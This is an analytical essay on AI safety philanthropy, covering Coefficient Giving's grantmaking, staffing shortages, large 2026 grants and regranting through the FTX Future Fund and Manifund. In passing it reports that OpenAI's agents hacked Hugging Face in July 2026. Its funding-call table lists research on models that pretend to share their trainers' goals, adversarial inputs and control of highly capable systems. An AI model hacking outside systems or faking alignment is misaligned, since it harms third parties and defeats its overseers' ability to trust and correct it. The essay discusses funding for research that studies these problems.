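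In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) wrote that the team had committed about $50 million in 2024 and that this was too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people, but also disappointment with the results of Open Philanthropy's earlier technical grants. In hindsight, he thought the organisation had taken too long to recognise that progress in AI was making technical research more valuable. A funder that is disappointed in its past grants has less reason to hire people to make more of them, so the lack of staff that kept spending low was itself partly a result of Open Philanthropy's low opinion of the research.

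### The 2025 open call

In early 2025, the new team opened the kind of broad call that Cotra had held back. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under the Open Philanthropy name, the team expected to spend about $40 million over five months, close to its total for all of 2024. It had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups.

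| Group | Areas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Finding inputs that make a model misbehave in ways its developers tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Testing when a model pretends to share its trainers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | Using a model's internal activity to monitor or steer it |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating how likely a model is to do something harmful but very rare |
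| Alternative approaches | 2 | New ideas for controlling systems far more capable than people |

The team marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to superintelligence. It acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew.

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the team aimed to reply within two weeks. If interested, the team asked for a full proposal and tried to decide within about two months. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and small ones would probably require only a short video call beyond the paperwork. Starting with a short expression of interest saved staff time, because an evaluator could read 300 words in a few minutes and spend hours only on promising proposals.

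The call closed on 15 April, though applicants the team had asked to revise their ideas had until 15 July. Others could still apply late but faced a high bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to other stages of the work. The team also warned that its bar for full proposals would rise as staff turned to other projects. A proposal that would have passed in May could therefore fail in September, even if the team had the same amount of money.

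Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It does not appear to have published how many applications it received or how many grants it made. Those numbers would be useful, especially if the team separated the proposals it rejected after investigation from those it had no time to investigate. Many rejections on the merits would support Favaloro's caveat. The team's later job notice is some evidence against it, since the notice mentioned triage and continued interest from researchers throughout the year, but it included no numbers.

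### How much of the growth came from hiring?

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the team's total giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million, across more than 200 grants, in 2025. Jake Mendel had earlier put the 2024 total at $40 million and expected more than $140 million for 2025. The figures differ because they date from different times and probably because they count different things, but in both sets spending roughly tripled.

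| Period | People making technical grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson, with half of Bergal's time | Well below $25 million a year |
| 2022 | Karnofsky and Bergal alongside other work, then Cotra | About $25 million |
| 2023 | Cotra, with one hire due in October | About $25 million by mid-October |
| 2024 | Cotra, then Favaloro's new team | $40 million to $50 million |
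| 2025 | Three investigators by late in the year | $157 million |

The argument that hiring caused the growth in grants depends on Mendel's report that grants tripled along with headcount while impact per dollar stayed about the same. If a shortage of good proposals had been the main limit, the extra grants should have been noticeably weaker.

However, several other things changed in the same year. Leadership had decided to spend more. The funder said in its 2026 letter that better AI models had made safety experiments easier, so more money and people could produce more useful research. The open call brought in applicants who had previously had nowhere to apply, and a quicker approval process for that call let the same staff make more grants. Open Philanthropy needed staff to run the call, but it could have changed the approval process without hiring anyone.

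Some of the growth also came from large grants to groups that investigators knew well. Such grants need less staff time per dollar. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Open Philanthropy already supported, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025. Coefficient Giving was one of the main funders, though the announcement does not make clear how much it gave.

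The rest of the organisation's AI work offers a rough comparison. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives combined totals for technical safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Subtracting the technical team's giving leaves $122 million and $194 million, a rise of about 60%. If the technical team's giving had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $73 million in 2025. The team gave $157 million, or $84 million more. If the team grew from one investigator to three, as Mendel's figures imply, each new investigator would account for about $42 million of that difference.

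This comparison is only an illustration. It may understate the effect of staff because other teams were hiring too, or overstate it because the prospects for technical research probably improved more than those for the other work. The figure is at least in the same range as Muehlhauser's estimate for a new grantmaker's first year.

The number of grants also says something about how thoroughly the team could investigate. Three people with 1,200 hours each for grantmaking would have had at most 18 hours per grant, including the time they spent on rejected proposals. Colleagues may have done some of the work, and the estimate of hours is rough. Still, 18 hours is less than half of the 40 assumed earlier. The average grant was below $800,000, so the team tripled its spending while still making many fairly small grants. (Manifund's count of 232 grants for all of Coefficient's AI safety work that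 year probably missed some, perhaps because the funder's public database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.)

The claim that grant quality stayed constant is the weakest part of the evidence. The team was judging its own work when many of the 2025 grants had barely begun to produce results, and it could easily have missed a modest fall in quality. Outside researchers could provide more convincing evidence by scoring a mixed sample of 2024 and 2025 grants without knowing each grant's year, although they too would mostly have to judge plans rather than results.

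### From $10,000 to $1 million

Mendel gave an example of how a grantmaker can do more than choose between applications. Around late 2024, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel talked with Gross several times and encouraged a more ambitious plan. Further conversations, which also involved Rajashree Agrawal, led to a $1 million grant to try to found something in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should.

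Gross and Agrawal later started Theorem, a company in that field. It got into the startup programme Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. The founders said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

A grantmaker who only read applications would probably have simply approved or rejected the $10,000 request. The case helps explain Favaloro's surprise at how few excellent proposals were ready to fund, since this one began as a small request for computing power. But Mendel chose the example from dozens of grants. Investors also value a company for its likely profits, which may have little to do with AI safety. It is also unclear how often similar encouragement leads someone to spend $1 million on a plan that fails.

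### Why hiring was slow

Cotra started hiring in early 2023, after dealing with the emergency grants. She began with a private search because it took less administration, and made one hire. That autumn, the team joined a public recruitment round for more than 20 jobs across Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks. When Mendel received an offer about a year later, the team said it had no other candidates if Mendel declined. In late 2025, the team wanted three or four more grantmakers but was not confident of finding them.

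Mendel thought the main reason was that fewer people applied than expected. The team looked for people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them wanted to stay in research. Knowing many people in the field also helped, but those who did were usually settled in other jobs. Some strong researchers applied but were unsuitable, because grantmaking requires skills that research does not. One critic of Coefficient sent the team a list of about ten people with the expertise it lacked. Many of them did not want to give up their current work but would have considered regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion.

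Pay may have put some people off. In its late 2025 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving offered about $126,000 to $171,000 for the most junior position and $212,000 to $287,000 for the most senior, with more for exceptional candidates. Some of the people it wanted could earn millions a year in safety jobs at AI companies and believed they would do about as much good there. In early 2026 it was considering higher pay, though it did not intend to match the companies. Doubling the top salary for an investigator who moves $50 million a year in grants would cost about 0.6% of that money. Raising pay is therefore cheap compared with leaving the money unspent, although other employees and grantees would probably expect higher salaries too.

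The formal requirements were fairly broad. The most junior role called for about six months to two years of relevant experience, which could include a research training programme. Coefficient has since offered temporary places through one such programme, MATS. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, these fellows help lead grant investigations and look for new projects. The team can see fellows do the job before offering them a permanent one, but someone has to supervise them.

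Recruitment is slow. Candidates had to apply by 24 November 2025, and the team hoped to make offers in February, after a paid six-to-eight-hour work test and interviews. The team had only three investigators, so hiring presumably took some of their time away from grantmaking.

The team could have hired faster by accepting weaker candidates, but it planned to lower its bar only slightly. Mendel estimated that an unfilled job kept tens of millions of dollars from worthwhile projects. A somewhat weaker grantmaker would have to make many bad grants to be worse than a vacancy. But Coefficient gives its technical grantmakers unusual freedom and often relies on their opinion of a whole research agenda, so one person with poor judgement could misdirect much of a small field. It could limit new staff to renewals and small grants, but Cotra's experience suggests that supervising them might take as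 much time as they saved.

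## Coefficient Giving in 2026: larger grants, faster approval and a dispute about the shortage

Like the technical team, Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team struggled to hire. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the team, wrote while recruiting in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the job often stays empty because there is no acceptable second choice. Coefficient's hiring rounds regularly end with fewer hires than planned, and it extended the deadline for this round by a week because too few people had applied.

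He expected a new grantmaker to move $30 million or more in the first year. Some of that money would probably have moved anyway, since a new hire may take over renewals that a busy colleague would otherwise have found time for. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the notice for the same hiring round (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), gives a lower average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker, but notes that many move over $50 million in their first year.

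Unspent money is also delayed rather than lost. If a dollar does 20% less good after a year's wait, holding back $30 million for a year is about as bad as wasting $6 million, which is still many times a grantmaker's salary.

Julian Hazell, who left the governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years, regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed for lack of staff. New project ideas also came up steadily and went unexplored. In his experience, even a week of shallow research into a neglected subject could turn up exciting things to fund. Hazell was no longer recruiting for Coefficient, though he was joining another funder and wanted more people to become grantmakers. However, nobody evaluated the rejected and delayed proposals, so it is unclear how many were good enough to fund.

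### The closed governance call

The governance team also closed its open call for applications on 25 January 2026. It had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but had warned applicants that it might have to pause if it lacked the staff to evaluate applications. Coefficient Giving said it wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling critical gaps itself. It expected its total giving for AI governance to keep growing, so it was not short of money.

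When the team closed the call, it must also have thought that an hour spent reading applications did less good than an hour spent looking for founders. Either the applications were mostly unremarkable or the team had high hopes for its own ideas. Coefficient does not appear to have published how many applications it received or what share it funded, so it is hard to tell which.

Groups the team did not already know probably lost the most. The call covered six subjects, including law, international agreements and technical tools for enforcing rules on AI. Applicants started with a form that was supposed to take no more than an hour, and the team aimed to answer everyone within three weeks. It preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and asked smaller projects to try other funders first. The Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious alternative for those projects, closed later in 2026.

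### Five organisations and $50 million

A commenter named Scott, very probably Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, objected to Muehlhauser's post. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's own view of the world: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the abilities and behaviour of advanced AI systems; MATS, the research training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration, not as considered recommendations.

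Scott then pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him. In a month or two, they give millions of dollars to groups like these, largely because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works, in which case it must be fairly easy and Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it is too hard to do well in that time, in which case the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was desperate for grantmakers and these groups still needed money.

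The arithmetic supports Scott's view. At 40 hours per grant, five grants would take 200 hours, a sixth of one investigator's annual grantmaking time. They would total $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expected to spend in 2026. Lack of staff time could explain why one of the five was waiting for an answer, but it can't easily explain why all five stayed short of money for long.

Another reader noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of them, most within the past year. The dispute was therefore about how much more they should get and why Coefficient had not already given it.

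Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons for funding gaps: a group may want other donors, its extra spending may fall below Coefficient's funding bar, it may have only recently found a use for more money, or it may be waiting in the queue. More staff at Coefficient would help only with the last two. Larger or longer grants would also reduce repeat requests, and a grantmaker at another funder could help a group that wants more varied donors.

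He added that some gaps are only apparent, because Coefficient has approved a large grant but the news has not spread. He did not estimate how common each reason was, so his reply doesn't show how much of the unmet need comes from a lack of staff.

The funding bar is the hardest of these to reconcile with his main claim. Money that would otherwise sit in an account for a year could go to a well-known group whose plans fall slightly below the bar. The best reason to hold it is that Coefficient can spend it next year, when it expects to have more staff and better projects. That makes sense if the extra good is worth the delay. But Coefficient has also argued that progress in AI makes early spending especially valuable, which strengthens the case for lowering the bar now.

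Scott's argument about the Survival and Flourishing Fund also has a gap. The fund's grants could be useful and quick to evaluate but still fall below Coefficient's bar. They could also be valuable mainly because they come from a different funder. Muehlhauser knew of reasons to doubt some of the recipients and wondered whether evaluators with more time and background knowledge would have chosen them. One reader suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. That would take little staff time and could prevent duplicated work and bad grants.

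Muehlhauser also said that most of the new staff time on his team would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking. On this account, Coefficient needs new people to work out which organisations are missing, such as more specialist auditors or a credible scorecard for AI companies, and to recruit founders for them, rather than to make another grant to METR. This work moves less money per hour than renewals do, so a new grantmaker who spends most of the week on it would move $30 million mainly through the renewals and applications handled in the remaining time. Both parts of the job may be valuable, but the dollar figure is a poor measure of the part that Muehlhauser considered most neglected.

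Another critic thought the field might already have enough grantmakers. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and governance, Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers means one for every 23 to 47 people. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if funded. The critic still disagreed, arguing that plenty of money and few places to spend it could also mean that some grantmakers should leave to do the work themselves. The answer depends on how many capable people a typical grantmaker brings into the field who would not have come otherwise, and no funder seems to have measured that.

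### How spending nearly tripled

Coefficient's spending grew quickly while this argument went on. Its commitments to technical safety, security and training, which had doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient Giving said in September. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. (The description of these totals does not mention governance, and it is unclear whether they include the more than $140 million that Muehlhauser's team moved in 2025.)

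Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient would give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. About half would go to AI, up from roughly a third in 2025.

The growth does not fit well with the simplest version of the staffing argument. In the spring, Coefficient Giving forecast about $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. By September it expected to exceed that on AI alone, and had already given more than $150 million for biosecurity. Applications for the spring hiring round closed only in late May, so those recruits can have contributed little to the growth. The technical team had been hiring since late 2025, and people who joined early in the year may have contributed more. Even so, Manifund counted only about 30 to 43 people working on Coefficient's AI grants between July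 and November. The August total works out to $8 million to $12 million per person in one month, about the same as the yearly average in the hiring notice.

Much of the change came from working differently. In March, Berger set a goal of growing without becoming slow or bureaucratic, according to Coefficient Giving's summary of his annual letter. That spring, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking. Staff shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient cut the hours per grant (*h* in the earlier formula) while raising the average grant size (*a*). It also freed up senior staff time, which the formula leaves out.

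Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Four of that year's AI grants show how the new approach works.

| Recipient | Work | Amount | Known terms or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Research on keeping very capable AI under control, with AI doing part of the work | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
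| Redwood Research | Technical safety research, including how to use AI models that may be untrustworthy | More than $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI | Public data and analysis on AI progress | $68 million | Three-year renewal |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety | $10 million to start | Approved 12 days after the first conversation |

Together they come to about $308 million, nearly as much as the portfolio's total for 2025. Resolution's grant alone is slightly larger than everything the technical team gave that year.

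Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, was also very new. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July that it had been founded in June. Coefficient's guidance allows four to six months for a complex or multi-year grant, yet it decided on its largest AI safety grant in six weeks. Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, got an answer in less than two weeks. His reputation presumably made his mathematical ability easier to judge, but a mathematics prize is little evidence of whether someone can build an institute.

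Grantmakers also encouraged established groups to ask for more. Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith, and within a year Jake Mendel and a colleague, Matt MacDermott, recommended roughly twice as much. Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient has urged its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries for sought-after staff. It reasons that organisations take time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It also wants grantees to be ready if many new donors arrive.

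### What large grants save, and what they risk

Large grants save a lot of staff time. In 2025, the technical team moved $157 million. If its three investigators each had 1,200 hours for grantmaking, that was about $44,000 per hour. At that rate, the $308 million in the four large grants would take about 7,000 hours, or nearly six investigators' grantmaking time for a year. Even if each of the four took 200 hours, they would take only 800 in total. The difference is about five investigators' grantmaking time for a year, which is more investigators than the technical team was hoping to hire in late 2025. Longer grants also save time on renewals. Epoch, for example, should not need another until 2029 unless it grows faster than planned.

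A mistake on a larger grant wastes more money. Suppose another 100 hours of checking had a 1% chance of revealing that the unconditional $108 million for Resolution would be wasted. On average, the checking would save about $1.1 million, or $11,000 per hour. For a $2 million grant, the same hours and the same 1% chance would save only $200 per hour.

For comparison, if money does 20% less good after a year's delay, an hour spent moving $44,000 a year sooner is worth about $9,000. These rough assumptions suggest that quick checks make sense for small and medium grants, but much less sense for the largest. Coefficient may have done a great deal of work in the six weeks that Resolution waited, but it has not published the hours spent or how many people approved the grant.

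The conditional part of Resolution's grant offers some protection. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the last $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient can watch the organisation grow before committing about a third of the money, which takes far less staff time than predicting its growth in advance. These conditions show whether Resolution can use the money, but not whether its research is good. Resolution could hire quickly, run many experiments and learn little. Good research may also be hard to recognise, since Resolution would consider it useful to find evidence that the problem is harder than people think.

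An investigator who has spent weeks persuading a group to double its budget is no longer a neutral judge of whether it should. When only one other person has to approve the grant, that person may be the only real check, because the group is unlikely to object even if it privately doubts that it can grow so fast. Mendel's work with the founders of Theorem shows that this kind of encouragement can work, but that grant was for $1 million.

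Large grants can also make recipients more dependent on Coefficient. Resolution is starting with no other funder, although it hopes to raise money elsewhere once it has results. Other donors may assume that a group with $70 million from Coefficient does not need their help.

Dependence on philanthropy matters particularly for groups that scrutinise AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to study the incident. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

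Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that two existing donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit several funders at once. Multi-year commitments would protect recipients for a while if the donors kept to them, but would leave Coefficient less free to help anyone else.

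Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, described a similar trade-off in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation with Berger. Reich has found that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend the money in their lifetimes and don't want a large staff. They can usually have only two of the three. Reich thought that giving through an organisation such as Coefficient could let them avoid this trade-off. The donors don't have to hire staff, but Coefficient then has to find enough grantmakers to spend their money quickly and well.

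### Project Tailwind

Most of the time saved so far has come from giving more to people Coefficient Giving already knew or could easily assess. Finding new founders takes longer. In September 2026, Coefficient tried to attract more of them with *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects. It is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty for referrals that lead to successful founders, and holding pitch days with other organisations.

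Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and growing an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Backing an exceptional founding team, or expanding an organisation with a strong record |

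Promising candidates send a proposal and then pitch it in a short meeting. The strongest can go straight to the meeting, and Coefficient aims to decide quickly afterwards. Founders who make good progress can apply for the next level after as little as three months, so Coefficient can start small and learn from their work. But each founder who reapplies adds another application to review.

The call saves staff time partly by offering applicants less. The governance team had promised to answer everyone, but Tailwind's staff do not expect to, and they may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. They automatically filter out proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI and those their software identifies as written by AI. The filtering is understandable when anyone can produce a plausible proposal in minutes, but such software makes mistakes, and a founder whose proposal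 is wrongly rejected may never find out why nobody replied.

Tailwind also reverses some of Coefficient's earlier caution about new organisations. The governance call discouraged proposals for new groups with broad aims, and the technical team held new organisations to a higher standard in 2025. Both policies gave potential founders less reason to apply, so they may have caused some of the shortage of founders that Coefficient now reports. If so, Tailwind could attract good people who had ruled out starting an organisation.

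Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck to progress, while the announcement that introduced the project said staff time was the main limit on Coefficient's own impact. Both can be true, because a field may lack founders while its largest funder lacks people to find and advise them. In that case, more grantmakers would help only if they brought in founders who would not otherwise have come forward. Coefficient could provide evidence on this by reporting how many Tailwind founders its staff and scouts recruited, how many applied on their own, and how each group turned out. It does not appear to have published any Tailwind results yet.

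### Who counts as a suitable grantmaker

In its September announcement, Coefficient also said it would keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. It was therefore reporting both a staff shortage and a high funding bar, and it did not say how many good proposals went unfunded because of each.

The spring hiring round sought at least ten people across five teams, including biosecurity. By September, Coefficient had finished hiring for its AI programmes, but it does not appear to have published how many people it hired. Manifund's count of staff on Coefficient's AI grant teams rose between July and November, which suggests that the round went reasonably well, though some of the new people may have come from separate searches. In July, Coefficient announced that Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, had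 joined to lead its public policy work. It was looking for more grantmakers to work under him.

Experienced managers seem to be the hardest to find. In an earlier 2026 notice, Coefficient Giving said that leadership capacity was becoming a more important constraint, and advertised for up to four generalists to support senior staff. Hazell had told Scott that many bright young people applied, but few candidates had about six years of experience and could manage others and build a team.

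Scott replied that job advertisements should then make this clear, because otherwise thousands of able people put a lot of effort into applying for jobs they have no chance of getting. Muehlhauser disagreed with part of Hazell's account. He said that many generalist jobs suited recent graduates, and that four people his team had hired at about that stage had moved large sums within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. If that is typical, Coefficient may be overlooking suitable people elsewhere, and a wider search might ease the shortage without lowering standards.

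Hazell thought that Coefficient had probably hired too slowly in the past, though he understood why funders are careful about hiring. A manager can read a new researcher's paper before publication, but a busy manager may not be able to tell whether a new grantmaker has misjudged an applicant. Under the faster approval process, only one other person approves a typical grant, so Coefficient relies more on each grantmaker's judgement and has more reason to be selective about whom it hires.

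## Regranting: the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

Regranting lets experts, called regrantors, direct grants without leaving their jobs. A funder's staff vet each regrantor once, give them a budget, and then check the resulting grants only briefly.

The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a large scale in 2022, with money mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an online platform for grants, has done regranting for AI safety on a much smaller scale every year since 2023.

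### From donor to grantee

The Future Fund began by inviting 21 people to be regrantors, and anyone else interested could apply (FTX Future Fund, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). The staff wanted people who had good judgement and knew people the staff didn't, and preferred those without easy access to money. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars and expired after six months. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants.

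A regrantor found a project, talked to the people behind it and recommended an amount. Staff then checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, and usually approved the grant within 72 hours. They could refuse a grant, and were less likely to approve one for a group that other EA funders already supported.

Manifund works in a similar way. In its first round, it let its anonymous main donor nominate the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, while its staff chose those with $50,000. Manifund did not pay the regrantors. Its staff can veto a grant for any reason, though they promise to defer strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, but staff look at those grants more closely. The biggest difference is that Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasoning for every grant, whereas the Future Fund kept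 its list of regrantors private.

Suppose a funder's staff spend 20 hours choosing a regrantor, who then makes ten grants that each need an hour of central checks. The staff spend 30 hours in total. If they investigated the ten grants themselves, they would spend 130 hours, even at the low end of Open Philanthropy's 2017 guess. But much of the 100 hours saved is work that the regrantor now does.

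The funder also gives up some control. Its staff no longer compare each project with everything else they could fund, and two regrantors may use very different standards. If a regrantor has poor judgement, the central checks will catch grants that look dangerous or improper, but probably not those that are merely useless.

### The Future Fund's three routes

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 to test several ways of giving money away quickly. Its staff included Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reported that regrantors made most of the grants, but staff gave out most of the money.

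| Route | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

These figures cover all the fund's causes. In AI, regrantors made 60 of the 76 grants, which accounted for about $11 million of the $20 million granted.

The team was most enthusiastic about regranting. Most of the projects that regrantors found were new to the team, and they seemed about as good as its other grants. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even including setup. That comparison covers only the fund's own staff, so it apparently excludes regrantors' hours.

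The open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Staff could quickly reject most of the rest, but spent a lot of time debating borderline cases. The call took about twice as long as they had hoped and attracted few founders from outside the field. One reader pointed out that three weeks was very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. The staff's own grants went about as expected. They were good and quick to make, but other funders would probably have supported the best of them anyway.

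Regranting's saving in staff time per dollar depends heavily on a few large grants. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up about $23 million of the $31 million, including $5 million to Ought for an AI research assistant, while 110 grants below $50,000 totalled only $2 million. The saving is therefore weak evidence about the small, obscure projects that regrantors are supposed to be especially good at finding.

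More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, though they still had over three months left. Some of the others had already spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund had vetted over 100 people, and much of that vetting had not yet led to any grants.

The Future Fund had also partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants through a simplified form. This could have been a useful experiment, because the two groups should have been similar at the start. The team planned a fuller review after October, but FTX collapsed in November and the review seems never to have appeared.

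### What the collapse did to grantees

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, saying that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). One doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave his programme when his grant never arrived (The Deep Dive, *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*). Others had received their money but did not know whether they should return it, or whether a court would make them. Open Philanthropy's emergency call helped some of the affected grantees.

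Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX customers, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of the case, and a jury convicted him in 2023. The company's new managers tried to recover its donations to repay the people it owed. By the time of a 2024 examiner's report, which Open Philanthropy's lawyers discussed in *FTX Examiner Report*, the managers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Some people with grants below $50,000 also received letters demanding repayment. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, and most remaining grantees should now be safe, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

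Regranting did not cause this, since grants from the staff and the open call depended on the same donor and failed in the same way. But it may have affected who suffered, because regrantors supported many students and people changing careers, who rarely have savings to cover a missing grant. Having several donors or paying grants in full upfront would protect these people better than returning decisions to central staff.

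### Manifund's smaller version

One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, started Manifund in 2023 and copied the regranting model with far less money.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2023 | Manifund, 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 14 at launch | 13 |
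| Budget each | $100,000 to a few million | $50,000 to $400,000 | Usually $100,000 or more |
| Total | More than $100 million set aside | About $2 million planned | $2 million granted |
| Speed | Approval usually within 72 hours | Under two weeks expected | Payment in under a week when needed |

Manifund's regranting started slowly. A week after the public launch, its *What we're funding (week 1)* reported plenty of interest from would-be regrantors but disappointment at the number and value of the grants. The pace had improved by the 2025 round, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Regrantors spent nearly their whole budget in that round, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. They made 146 grants, about half of them for $5,000 or less. Many paid for things a large funder would hardly consider, such as $502 towards a researcher's trip to a conference.

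Manifund would like regrantors to work at least five hours a month. If all 13 worked exactly five hours a month for the 15 months of the round, they spent 975 hours in total, or almost seven hours per grant, and granted about $2,000 per hour. That is at the bottom of the range estimated earlier for the Long-Term Future Fund, so regrantors are probably no faster than other people who make small grants. Their advantage is that they add hours funders could not otherwise have hired. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, is unlikely to become a full-time grantmaker for small projects.

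The central staff can be very small as a result. Manifund's funder bulletin lists one full-time employee for all of the platform's AI safety grants in 2025. Those grants came to about $6 million, only part of which was regranting.

### Do regrantors find people whom others miss?

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In August 2023, four regrantors gave its founders $143,200, their first funding for this research. Most of it came from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had mentored one of the founders, Jesse Hoogland. Richardson writes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that donors could see that Hubinger was an expert, but only someone in his position would have known so much about Hoogland.

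The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 a few months later. Richardson thought it would probably have done so without the regrants. Hoogland said the regrants let the team start months earlier and helped it win later grants, partly because other funders could read the regrantors' reasons. The case is better evidence that regranting is fast than that it finds people other funders would miss.

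Timaeus later received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, and in June 2026 it merged into Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculated what the regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup:

- Timaeus's assumed share of Resolution's grant: 20% × $160 million = $32 million
- Growth since 2023, when Timaeus raised about $600,000: $32 million / $600,000 = about 53 times
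- Value of the regrants: 53 × $143,000 = about $7.6 million

This is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has ever budgeted for regranting. But the 20% share is a guess, part of Resolution's grant is conditional, and the calculation measures later fundraising rather than useful research. The size of Coefficient's grant to Resolution also doesn't show that the grant was a good decision, though it may have been.

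Joel Becker's grant to Robert Long is a better example of local knowledge. In October 2023, Long wanted to study whether AI systems might be conscious, but he was unsure whether even to ask for the desk and model access he needed, so an open call would probably have missed him. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later. It has since raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

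Yet Becker did not think this was typical. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that his supposed advantage in finding projects had been "largely unimportant" for his first $50,000 budget. Only the grant to Long came from private knowledge he would have had anyway, and only one other came from asking his contacts for ideas. He suspected he had met too few people in person that year.

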